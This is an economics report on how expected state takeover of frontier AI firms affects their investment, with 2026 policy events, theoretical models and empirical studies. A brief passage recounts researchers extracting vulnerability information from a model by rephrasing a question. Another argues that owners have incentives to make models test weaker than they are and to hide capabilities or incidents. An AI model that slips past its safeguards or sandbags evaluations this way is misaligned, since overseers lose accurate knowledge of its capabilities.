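# How the expectation of a state takeover changes what AI firms invest, protect and pay out

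## What a state takeover of an AI firm would be, and why firms now expect one

A state takeover is any act that gives a government ownership or effective control of a firm, from buying a controlling stake to full nationalization. Governments have taken over oil fields, railways, steelworks and telephone companies, paying the owners anything from a generous price to nothing. Since early 2026, investors and officials in the United States have discussed possible takeovers of the frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

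An expected state takeover can affect an AI firm long before it happens. Data centers, research teams and a reputation for care all take years to earn back what the firm spends on them. Owners who doubt they will still own the firm by then have reason to spend differently now, even if no takeover ever occurs.

A few quantities describe their position. The takeover probability, p, is the chance that a takeover happens in the period the owners are considering, say the next five years. Firm value, V, is what the firm is worth to them without a takeover. Compensation, C, is what they receive if one happens. The gap between the two, V − C, is the uncompensated loss, and multiplying it by p gives the loss the owners should expect on average:

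expected loss = p × (V − C)

In an invented example, a firm is worth $100 billion, the chance of a takeover is 10%, and the state would pay $60 billion. The uncompensated loss would be $40 billion, so the expected loss is $4 billion. If the state would pay the full $100 billion, the owners would lose no money however likely the takeover was, and at any higher price they would gain. Lawyers use the word expropriation for a state's taking of private property, or of most of its value, whether or not the state pays. Expropriation risk has a narrower meaning, which is the chance, as owners see it, of a takeover that pays them less than they lose.

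The owners' choices affect all of these numbers. A better model raises V, and it may also raise C, depending on how the state calculates the price. If the state takes over firms whose models become too capable, a better model also raises p.

### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

The mildest form is a binding order, in which officials tell the firm to do something or stop doing it, while the owners keep their shares, their profits and control of every other decision. One American law that authorizes such orders is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes it as authority for the president to influence domestic industry in the interests of "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly redefined more broadly. Title I of the act lets the president make a company accept certain contracts and fulfill them ahead of its other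 customers' orders.

A veto is a standing power of the same kind: the firm needs the state's consent for a whole class of decisions, such as releasing a model or selling it abroad. The next step is a minority stake, which gives the state a share of the profits and perhaps some votes. Washington already holds one in the chipmaker Intel, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5%. The ladder is rough, since a stake that small, without votes, confers less control than a strong veto. Above the minority stake is a special share, often called a golden share, which carries named vetoes or the right to appoint directors without matching economic ownership. With enough of these rights, the state can settle the firm's main decisions while private investors hold nearly all the stock. At the top is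 full ownership, where the state takes the profits, bears the losses and owes the former owners whatever C turns out to be.

A state takeover occurs when the state gains effective control of a firm. It can do this in one transaction, by acquiring a large stake or a special share. It can also gain control without buying anything, through many orders and vetoes, though a single order is not enough. If the government buys the company, it has to name a price, which the owners can dispute in court, but if it restricts the company's product, it lowers V and normally pays them nothing.

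### The events of 2026

Washington required information from AI developers before it gave them other orders. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. A June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, treats this requirement, which fell short of a seizure, as the point at which the government's exceptional view into private models became normal.

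Anthropic and the Pentagon came into open conflict in February 2026. Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems, but it did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models for any lawful purpose and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get them. Anthropic refused. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

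The threat is hard to reconcile with the designation, because compelling a firm under the Act assumes that the state cannot do without it, whereas the designation marks it as a supplier to avoid. Only compulsion is anything like a takeover. The designation deprives the owners of a customer and may scare off others.

The courts have not settled how much protection a firm has against the government. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Owners can find support in these rulings both for expecting judges to stop a harsher measure and for expecting them to allow it.

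On Friday, June 12, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. According to press reports summarized in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the trouble started when researchers at Amazon, which is both a large investor in Anthropic and a competitor, found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models would provide the same information without the rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that described the capability as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

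The restriction was temporary, and the lost weeks of sales probably mattered less to investors than what it revealed about procedure. The government offered no public evidence for its claim, and The Cairo Review found no settled answer to who may decide that a model should be released, delayed or withdrawn. Intelligence agencies, White House officials, cloud providers and the developer appear to have improvised. For shareholders, Roytburg concluded, this meant that the government could switch off the flagship product of a company valued at close to $1 trillion overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. Linthicum also thought OpenAI might hesitate before shipping its next model, though this was a guess made within days of the order. Nolan reports that by October, Anthropic's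 prospectus for its share offering listed possible nationalization among the political risks.

During these fights, the state also formed closer ties with developers through agreements. In May the Department of War announced deals with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An executive order of June 2 rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access before release, under classified testing and confidentiality rules. The Cairo Review calls the result "state access without formal state control". Outsiders have had trouble judging how voluntary the process is. In September a group of AI policy advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the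 administration had kept the framework behind the order confidential, so the public could not see what officials might ask for when a model alarms them.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, whose place SpaceX takes in later government statements. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

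- controls inside the company that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they identify.

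The accord's terms name no capability level, incident or date that would trigger a takeover or give the state a stake, a veto or any other right over a signatory. They also create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it mentions legal force only in saying that codifying the measures in laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

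On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the six companies added deadlines to the accord. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could still affect p indirectly, because auditors and board committees produce written findings in which a later government could look for grounds to intervene, if it could obtain them.

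As of early December 2026, the United States has not nationalized any frontier AI developer, and the six signatories deal with the task force as private companies. Firms "expect" a takeover only in the sense that their owners have reason to put p above zero and to think about what would change it. The year's events are good evidence that the government will give drastic orders at short notice, but much weaker evidence that it is preparing to buy or seize a firm. A mention of the risk in a prospectus adds little evidence, since companies list remote dangers there to protect themselves from lawsuits.

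### Soft nationalization

On one account, the state will acquire control piece by piece and may never need ownership, a process writers call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review describes three stages. The first is visibility, through reporting duties, model evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters and security requirements. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over some training runs and deployments, who may use a model, and whether a developer may release the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. The third is operational integration, in which the firm does classified development and depends on defense contracts, and the government directs part of its computing capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only after a crisis or if those stages disappoint the government.

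The argument for this path starts with the difficulty of a direct takeover, which would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. The developers are also tied to cloud contracts, chip supply, energy deals and consumer products, so a government could not easily separate out the model-building part. Officials mostly want specific things, such as early access to models or a say over dangerous releases, and they can get those without owning a share. China offers some support for this reasoning. Beijing has far more leverage over its companies than Washington has, and The Cairo Review argues that it therefore has less need for formal seizure, which might also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable.

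The likelihood of a takeover depends heavily on how frightened the government is. Legal difficulty and expense deter officials who regard AI as an important industry with some security problems. Those obstacles would matter far less if the same officials came to believe that a private company was about to build something that could decide a war. The government might well then accept years of litigation over compensation.

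Whether nationalization has begun also depends on how it is defined. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence, export controls and the allocation of computing power as steps in nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that standard, many defense contractors and chipmakers are partly nationalized too. The Cairo Review says soft nationalization is under way, but it judged in June that the United States was not close to formal nationalization. For predicting what owners will do, the label matters less than which decisions and returns they stand to lose.

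### What could set a takeover off

A takeover trigger is a condition under which a takeover becomes lawful or likely. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward its third stage or past it: a model that crosses a recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning; a training run or a jump in capability that officials learn about too late; military dependence on the models; and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Owners will care most about how much their own conduct affects each one.

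If reaching a capability threshold triggers the takeover, the same research that raises V also raises p. As a model nears the threshold, the owners therefore have reason to slow down, stop just short, or let the model look weaker in tests than it is. They also have reason to keep quiet about what the model can do, because being candid can concede part of the case for state control. In The Cairo Review's reading, Anthropic had already conceded the main premise of that case, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, when it withheld an earlier Mythos model from general release and gave it only to selected partners.

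An incident trigger, such as a theft of model weights or a harmful accident, gives owners a reason to spend money on prevention, which lowers p. But owners can also lower p by hiding an incident, although a government that discovers the concealment may take it as a reason to step in. If one company's accident would lead to the takeover of all of them, each company gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and remains exposed to the others' carelessness.

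Emergencies are different because a developer can do almost nothing about a war or a rival state's breakthrough, so the prospect of one gives it no reason to hold back a model or hide an accident. It can still reduce how much its owners would lose in a takeover by holding fewer assets that the state could take or by arranging the terms of compensation beforehand.

Politics is the trigger that most resembles the Pentagon dispute, which was about what the customer might do with the model and who would decide. (The June order had mixed triggers, since officials reacted to a reported flaw that worried them because of what the model could do.) Where p depends on the goodwill of particular officials, a firm can lower p by pleasing them, whether by lobbying, taking on defense work or offering the government shares. Kalash suggests that a state stake of 1, 2 or 5% could serve an AI company as "political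 insurance". A firm can also give up whatever the officials object to, which in Anthropic's case was two limits on dangerous uses of its models.

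## Why owners invest less when they expect to lose the firm

Before a company builds a $10 billion data center, it can still go to another country, choose a smaller project or keep its money, so a government that wants the data center has to offer acceptable terms. Once the company has built it, most of the money is sunk, because selling the site and equipment would recover only a fraction of it. The government can then raise taxes, dictate prices or take over the data center. Unless the government takes it over, the company will keep it running as long as revenue covers the running costs, because closing it would not recover the construction money. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits the fact that another has already spent money it cannot get back. An owner who expects this will build a smaller data center or none at all.

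Lower investment can hurt the government too, because it leaves less industry to tax or take. The government would gain from promising to leave the returns alone, if investors believed it. But once investors have built, the government is tempted to break that promise, and officials can seldom bind their successors.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's research on multinational companies, gave the best-known account of hold-up by governments in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. He called it the obsolescing bargain and applied it to natural resources. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the sequence. A country needs a foreign company's capital and skills, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has invested, the government can use its mines or wells as leverage against it. Over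 the years local firms learn the business, and the country needs the foreign company less. If the project turns out much more profitable than anyone expected, the original terms also start to look like a bad deal for the country. The government then demands more, and its demands can range from higher taxes to ownership of the whole operation.

A company's preparations may greatly affect how much it recovers after a state takeover. Theodore Moran's study, which Eden and her co-authors summarize, compared two American companies in Chile's 1971 copper nationalization. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no domestic allies and got nothing. Both companies faced the same government in the same year, but two cases are too few to prove that the alliances made the difference.

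Outside mining and oil, the pattern is weaker. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Where technology kept changing and production spanned many countries, the companies lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. Mexico's government, for instance, had the most leverage over foreign carmakers when they wanted to enter the country. Later, local suppliers and dealers depended on the carmakers, which could also always promise newer technology.

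A frontier AI developer looks more like one of Kobrin's manufacturers than like a copper mine, because a government that wants next year's model has a reason to keep the developer willing. The large difference is that Washington would be dealing with domestic companies. Vernon came to see similar pressure from home governments. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) finds a suggestion in Vernon's last book, from 1998, that rich countries' governments were also asking companies, "What have you done for me lately?" A home government can also cut off the kind of foreign sales that gave Kobrin's firms some of their strength.

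### Why the cost of capital seems to rise

The formal theory came from a different quarrel, between shareholders and a trade union. In the model of Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, the shareholders buy equipment first and bargain over wages afterwards, with no contract that would hold the union to an earlier deal. If the union has any power, it captures part of the return on equipment that it did not pay for. The shareholders therefore invest as if capital cost more than its market price. In a simple version of this bargain, where the other side captures a share β of the gains and equipment resells for s per dollar spent, a dollar of capital has an implicit cost of

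1 + β/(1 − β) × (1 − s)

With β at 30% and a resale value of 40 cents, each dollar of equipment effectively costs the shareholders about $1.26. If they could resell the equipment for the full dollar, the extra cost would disappear, because they could threaten to leave with all their money. Grout also found that a union above a certain level of power is worse off than it would be under binding contracts. The same should hold for a strong government, which has the most to gain from committing itself to binding terms.

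*Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) connects this theory with Vernon's. As a country develops, it needs the foreign company less, so terms that both sides accept today will usually seem to the country too generous to the company later. Both sides can anticipate this, which helps explain why investors ask for "stability agreements" and investment treaties that make the terms hard to revise. Such treaties protect foreign investors, so an American developer in a dispute with the US government has to rely on domestic courts and contracts.

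### Why investment can start low and rise

If a government can always take everything, it is puzzling that anyone invests at all. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, explain it by repetition. In their model a foreign company decides each year how much to invest, and then the host government either takes its agreed payment or seizes the whole output. No court can stop it. After a seizure, however, the company never invests there again. The government therefore keeps the agreement only if

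payment now + discounted value of future payments ≥ output it could seize now

A large investment immediately increases what the government could gain by seizing the output, so the company starts small. The company also delays paying the government, which strengthens the agreement because the government would forfeit those payments by seizing the output. As the payments draw closer, the government has more to lose, and the company can safely invest more.

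In one of their worked examples, good and bad years are equally likely, bad years produce no output, and a dollar next year is worth 87.5 cents today. By their formulas, investment starts at about 26% of the efficient level, the amount the company would choose if it could rely on the contract. The first three good years raise it to 43%, 70% and 100%, and bad years leave it unchanged. The government receives nothing until the step just before investment reaches the efficient level. If both sides value next year's dollar at less than about 67 cents, investment never reaches that level. The company's expected returns decline over time, much as Vernon had observed, and the version published in 1994 keeps both results.

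Companies stage investments in this way. Thomas and Worrall cite Moran's evidence that chemical and petrochemical firms departed from the cheapest engineering plan to have something new to offer when officials pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its tar sands project at Cold Lake, Canada, in 1981, after oil prices fell and the federal government introduced a new energy program. It later resumed the project in six stages.

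The arrangement depends on there always being another period. If both sides know which period is the last, the government will seize that period's output, so the company will not invest in it. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI. A government might decide that one particular model will settle a military contest, or that it can continue the research without the company. The threat to stop investing would then no longer deter a seizure. But American owners can sue for compensation, whereas the company in the model gets nothing, so how much they invest depends on what the state would pay.

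### How much less: the investment condition

Let k be the amount the owners invest. The firm's value without a takeover, V, and the compensation, C, may both depend on k. Owners who care only about the average outcome choose k to make this as large as possible:

(1 − p) × V(k) + p × C(k) − k

They keep adding money until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

(1 − p) × V′ + p × C′ = 1

Here V′ is how much one more dollar of investment raises the firm's value, and C′, the marginal compensation, is how much that dollar raises what the state would pay.

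Suppose that the firm's value is V = 2A√k, where k is the investment and A measures how productive it is. Returns diminish, so doubling the firm's value takes four times the investment. The marginal return is V′ = A/√k, and without takeover risk the owners stop investing at k = A², where V′ = 1. If A is 10 and the units are billions of dollars, they invest $100 billion in a firm worth $200 billion.

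If the takeover probability is 20% and the state would repay half of the firm's value, the condition becomes (0.8 + 0.1) × A/√k = 1. The owners then invest 0.81A², which is 19% below the no-risk level. If the state would instead pay a fixed sum regardless of investment, C′ is zero and the condition becomes 0.8 × A/√k = 1. The owners then invest 0.64A², which is 36% below the no-risk level. The table adds a third rule, under which the state refunds what the owners invested.

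| What the state would pay | Investment ($bn) | Firm value ($bn) | Payment in a takeover ($bn) | Owners' expected profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover risk | 100 | 200 | none | 100 |
| Half of the firm's value | 81 | 180 | 90 | 81 |
| A fixed $160 billion | 64 | 160 | 160 | 96 |
| A refund of the investment | 100 | 200 | 100 | 80 |

Owners who expect the fixed $160 billion lose nothing in a takeover, because their firm is worth the same amount. They still invest the least, since another dollar put into the firm adds nothing to the payment. Owners who expect a refund would lose $100 billion in a takeover and have the lowest expected profit in the table, yet they invest as if there were no risk. How much owners invest therefore depends on marginal compensation, while the total payment determines how well they do and whether they start the firm.

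Agreeing on a purchase price years ahead can lead a firm to invest less, even if the price is generous, unless the price formula credits later spending. If the state pays full market value, the firm invests as much as it would with no risk of takeover, though that may be more than is best for society.

The 19% and 36% figures depend on the assumption that value grows with the square root of k, so they are not forecasts. If value grew with k to the power 0.8, returns would diminish more slowly and the half-value rule would cut investment by 41%. With a power of 0.2, it would cut investment by only 12%. Takeover risk reduces investment most when an owner could still profitably invest much more, which is how AI developers describe their own position.

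### When success makes a takeover more likely

So far p has been a fixed number. Governments have more reason to take a firm that is doing well, however. Tomz and Wright (2008) reason that the temptation to expropriate opportunistically is greatest in booms, when the payments due to investors are largest, although desperate governments may also seize property in bad times. In AI a more capable model can raise p by frightening officials as well as by tempting them. If p rises with investment, the condition gains a term:

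(1 − p) × V′ + p × C′ − p′ × (V − C) = 1

The new term is p′, the increase in takeover probability caused by another dollar, times the uncompensated loss. The owners of the firm in the half-value row would lose $90 billion in a takeover. If another $1 billion of research raises the takeover probability by a tenth of a percentage point, their expected loss rises by $90 million, or 9 cents per added dollar.

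If the risk of a takeover jumps at a capability threshold, owners can decide to stop investing just before they reach it. Suppose p is 20% until investment reaches $70 billion, when the model crosses the threshold and p rises to 50%. Crossing adds about $25 billion to the expected loss, so the owners stop just short of $70 billion. Without the jump, they would have invested $81 billion. The size and direction of this effect depend on V − C. If the state would pay full value, the added loss is zero, and if it would pay more than that, the owners gain by crossing the threshold sooner.

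The probability of a takeover could also fall as a firm grows. The Mexican carmakers became safer as more local businesses came to depend on them, and an AI developer whose models run inside banks, hospitals and ministries might gain defenders in the same way. The net effect of growth depends on whether officials see the firm as a valuable employer or its models as a dangerous weapon.

### Which assets a state can take

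A state could seize some of the things an AI firm invests in far more easily than others. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, goes through them on the assumption that a determined government will find the legal means.

Data centers are the easiest to take. Land, buildings, gas turbines and grid connections stay where they are, and a skilled new operator could put them to use within weeks. Chips are nearly as easy to take, because any rival lab knows how to use them. The government can also press suppliers to send the next delivery to someone else, though that takes months or years to have an effect. Because others can use the chips, they have a resale value, which in Grout's model weakens hold-up if the owners can sell before the state steps in. Many developers rent their computing power, so the sunk cost falls on a cloud company.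 But the developers have signed purchase commitments worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, which they must pay even if their revenue drops.

Model weights are files, so the state can take a copy and leave the firm with the original. The owners then lose exclusivity. A seized model also loses value quickly, and jhallard expects it to fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter and perhaps behind what hobbyists can run within a year. Datasets and training methods are harder to reuse, because many suit one particular model design.

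A state that takes over a firm also gets its customer contracts, but customers can decline to renew them. The state can therefore destroy the contracts' value more easily than acquire it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy after the Commerce Department's June order on foreign users. A developer's foreign revenue thus depends on official permission, whoever owns the shares.

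Staff knowledge is the hardest asset to take. Much of it exists only as habit and judgment, and researchers can leave for a rival at will because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on very large pay packages but, in jhallard's account, still did not regain a place among the top labs. A government could likewise take over the buildings, the weights and the payroll and be unable to produce the next model. This gives owners some protection because the state would gain less from a takeover. The protection may not last, because the labs are automating their own research and jhallard expects power to shift towards a small group of executives, whom governments know how to handle.

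The prospect of compensation could lead fearful owners to cut research before data centers. A court can price a building from its invoices, so each dollar spent on it probably adds something to C. A court has no invoices for a half-finished research idea, and the owners may get nothing for it.

### Record spending in 2025 and 2026

If expropriation risk is holding back investment, the effect is not visible in total spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend over $720 billion in 2026 as a whole, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

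The timing also fits the theory poorly. In January the four companies' investment plans for the year totaled at least $640 billion. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February and the Commerce Department issued its order in June, yet by July the plans had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The only cut Fitzgerald records after that is $5 billion at Microsoft, which blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late.

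These figures do not refute the theory, because it compares investment with what owners would have spent without the risk, which nobody can observe. Demand has been rising fast, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found it strong in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. In the square-root example, an 11% rise in A, the productivity of investment, is enough to offset the 19% cut. The boom does, however, make it unlikely that these companies expect a large uncompensated loss soon.

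The simplest reason is that the perceived risk is low, and this is a good explanation for these four companies. Google owns a frontier developer and Meta builds its own models, but Amazon and Microsoft mostly sell computing power to many customers, and a government that wanted control of Claude would have little need to buy Amazon's data centers. Jhallard had predicted that evidence that nationalization was possible would frighten investors across the sector and put infrastructure commitments in doubt. The events of February and June did not affect the spending plans in this way. Either investors did not see them as steps towards nationalization, or demand outweighed the fear.

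Fast payback explains part of the spending. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) observes that frontier models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, so developers have to earn their money back quickly. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of a takeover in a given year if none has happened before, is 5%. A model that pays for itself in one year faces a 5% chance of a takeover before then, while a data center that needs fifteen years faces a 54% chance. Owners could therefore be less worried about a takeover when they fund training runs, but much of the record spending goes into buildings and power supplies that last far longer. The essay also gives the short life of models as a reason to doubt that the labs will ever be sustainably profitable, so some models may never earn back what they cost.

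The pressure to race explains continued investment by AI developers better than it explains investment by their landlords. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and they see no lasting barrier that stops one lab from overtaking another. A developer that falls behind loses users, then the data those users generate, then the investors who would have paid for the next model. In the investment condition, this makes V′ very large for developers near the front of the race. A 10% discount for takeover risk will hardly change the decision of a firm that expects to lose most of its value by slowing down. Rivals also face much the same risk, so none of them gains an obvious advantage from caution.

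The remaining possibility is that some investors expect the state to pay well, or to step in if the boom collapses. A rescue is a kind of takeover in which C may exceed V, so expecting one would encourage spending. The labs have enough debt to make this relevant. Woodward and Rogoyski write that few other industries would tolerate such a ratio of debt to income. In jhallard's scenario, the government guarantees a failing lab's loans and computing contracts in return for board seats, while the shares lose most of their value. That would protect lenders and cloud companies much more than the lab's owners, which could help explain why others keep building data centers for firms that do not yet make a profit. The evidence for this is thin, however, because nobody has promised such a rescue and strong demand is enough to explain the lending.

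## What the statistics show about expropriation risk and investment

Economists cannot observe what Google or Anthropic would have spent in 2026 if a takeover had been impossible, so they compare owners who face different levels of risk, such as farmers in Ghana, small manufacturers in Eastern Europe and oil companies around the world. In these comparisons, owners at higher risk generally invest less. The oil studies also show that governments tend to take assets when the assets are most valuable. It is harder to establish how much of the lower investment is due to the risk itself.

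### Why cause is hard to establish

Countries with insecure property rights invest less, but many of them are also poorer, more violent and less educated, and any of these could reduce investment. Low investment may also make property less secure, since a government with little industry to tax has less reason to treat investors well.

The risk is also hard to measure. Takeovers are rare, so researchers often use scores from companies that sell advice on political risk. Such a score is an expert's opinion, and an expert who sees a booming economy may well rate the country as safe.

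Counting actual takeovers avoids this problem but creates another. Governments seize mines and oil fields that have become valuable, often after companies have invested heavily in them. A researcher who compared seized sites with the rest might conclude that takeovers are associated with high investment.

One remedy is to find an event that changed the risk for some owners and not for others. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) describes such a test for oil and gas projects, based on the transition to a new world oil order. The transition changed the probability of expropriation in countries with weak institutions but not in countries with strong ones. The countries with strong institutions therefore show what would have happened without the change, if nothing else affected the two groups differently at the same time.

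### Farms and small firms

Farms are a good place to look for the effect of property rights because neighboring farmers share a climate, a government and a market but may hold their land on different terms. Timothy Besley's 1995 study of Ghana found a significant link between farmers' rights over land and their investment in it. Part of this link could come from investment improving rights, since a farmer may plant trees to strengthen a claim to the land, and Besley examined this possibility too. Goldstein and Udry (2017) describe land rights in Ghana's Eastern Region as complex and openly negotiable. They argue that when people hold unequal rights, the returns go to whoever has the power to enforce them. Two owners in the same village can therefore face different risks.

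In *Property Rights and Finance*, Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002) looked for the same effect in companies. In 1997 they surveyed about 300 private manufacturers in each of five post-communist countries: Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. The firms had seven to 270 employees, and their owners reported what share of their 1996 profits they had reinvested. They were also asked whether firms in their industry paid bribes for government services, paid bribes for licenses, or paid for protection. Each yes added a point to an index of insecurity, and one version of the index added another point if the owner thought the courts could not enforce a contract.

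A regression covering start-ups predicts that the most secure owners reinvest 55.1% of their profits and the least secure 33.5%, which is 39% less. The regression controls for country and industry, so this gap does not simply reflect differences between Poland and Ukraine. Insecure owners also had money to invest. Russian firms reported after-tax profits of 21% of sales, about twice the Polish rate, and having collateral for a bank loan made no significant difference to how much an owner reinvested.

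The result did not hold for firms spun off from state enterprises, where insecurity had no effect on reinvestment. Many Russian and Ukrainian owners did not answer the questions about bribes, so those two countries supplied only 14% of the observations in the main regressions. Owners who report bribery may also be pessimists who would have invested little anywhere.

Bribery can reduce the incentive to invest in the same way as the risk of a takeover. An official who takes 10% of the returns reduces the return on each dollar invested by 10%. A 10% chance of losing the firm without compensation has the same effect on owners who care only about the average outcome. But the survey recorded whether firms paid bribes, not what share of their returns they lost, so nobody can convert the 39% into an effect per percentage point of takeover probability.

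### Protection from the state and protection from other firms

A lender who distrusts a borrower can charge more interest or demand collateral, but owners have no such remedy against a government, because it enforces all contracts, including its own. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, tested whether this makes protection from the state more important for investment than good contract law. They measured protection from the state mainly by a one-to-seven score for the constraints on a country's rulers, and measured contract law by an index of the formalities a creditor must complete to collect on a bounced check.

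Richer countries may be able to afford better institutions, so Acemoglu and Johnson looked for historical causes of the institutions in former European colonies. Where disease killed many early settlers, the colonizers tended to set up governments that extracted wealth from the local population, and those countries still constrain their rulers less. British colonies received English common law, which requires fewer formalities to collect a debt. Acemoglu and Johnson then used only the differences in today's institutions that this history predicts, a technique called instrumental variables.

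In the main sample of 51 countries, strengthening the constraints on rulers by one standard deviation, or about two points on the scale, raised investment by about 9 percentage points of GDP. This is a large effect, since the average former colony invested only 12% of GDP. Contract rules had no detectable effect on investment.

The exact size of the effect deserves little trust, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 percentage points, and a plain correlation in the same data gives about 2. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute such gaps to crude measures of institutions, which weaken a plain correlation. But the larger estimate would be too high if settler deaths were linked to today's investment by some other route, such as disease. They reply that malaria and yellow fever, which caused most settler deaths, did much less harm to local adults with immunity, and that population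 density in 1500 gives similar results when it replaces settler deaths. But they could not separate the effect of education from that of property rights, because years of schooling follow property rights so closely.

### Oil wells and forests

Owners who may lose an asset have reason to care less about its future income. If the interest rate is 5% and the yearly chance of losing the asset is also 5%, they should value next year's income as if the interest rate were 10.5%. According to *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997), this risk should lead forest owners to cut sooner, because cutting takes little more than labor. But an oil company has to pay for exploration and equipment before it can sell anything, so the same risk can lead it to leave the oil in the ground.

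Bohn and Deacon measured ownership security with political records to avoid relying on expert opinion. Across 3,225 observations, each covering one country in one year, they estimated how investment varied with the type of government and with events such as revolutions and assassinations. They allowed for differences in income, schooling and trade. They combined the political effects into an index of ownership security and compared it with drilling, oil production and forest cover.

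An increase of one standard deviation in security was associated with 46% more drilling and 25% more production from the same reserves. Secure countries also lost forest more slowly, by 2.3 percentage points over five years, about half the average change in the 71 countries compared. Deacon and Bohn (2000), the published version, also finds that ownership risk has a large effect on both oil and forests.

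The index also allows a rough test of whether risk reduces investment most where spending is sunk. One standard deviation of the index corresponds to a difference in total investment of 4.3 percentage points of GDP, or 26% of the average investment rate. The 46% difference in drilling is nearly twice as large, and drilling also responded more strongly than other investment to frequent revolutions. Both results fit the theory, since the money spent on an exploration well is almost entirely sunk. But the drilling figures cover a different set of countries and years, and exploration may be more volatile than other spending.

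A more serious weakness is that the index changes little within any one country. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country with itself over time, the index's links with drilling and production were no longer statistically significant. Some lasting feature of unstable countries could therefore explain much of the pattern. For example, in the index, political purges are associated with higher investment, probably because purges were more common in Latin American countries than in African countries that invested less. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, moreover, companies extracted oil faster when ownership became less secure, as owners might if they wanted to get the oil out before losing the field.

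Expropriation risk does not stop investment altogether, because a profitable enough project is worth some risk. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) points out that foreign companies have kept investing in resource extraction despite its history of expropriation.

### Why takeovers follow high prices

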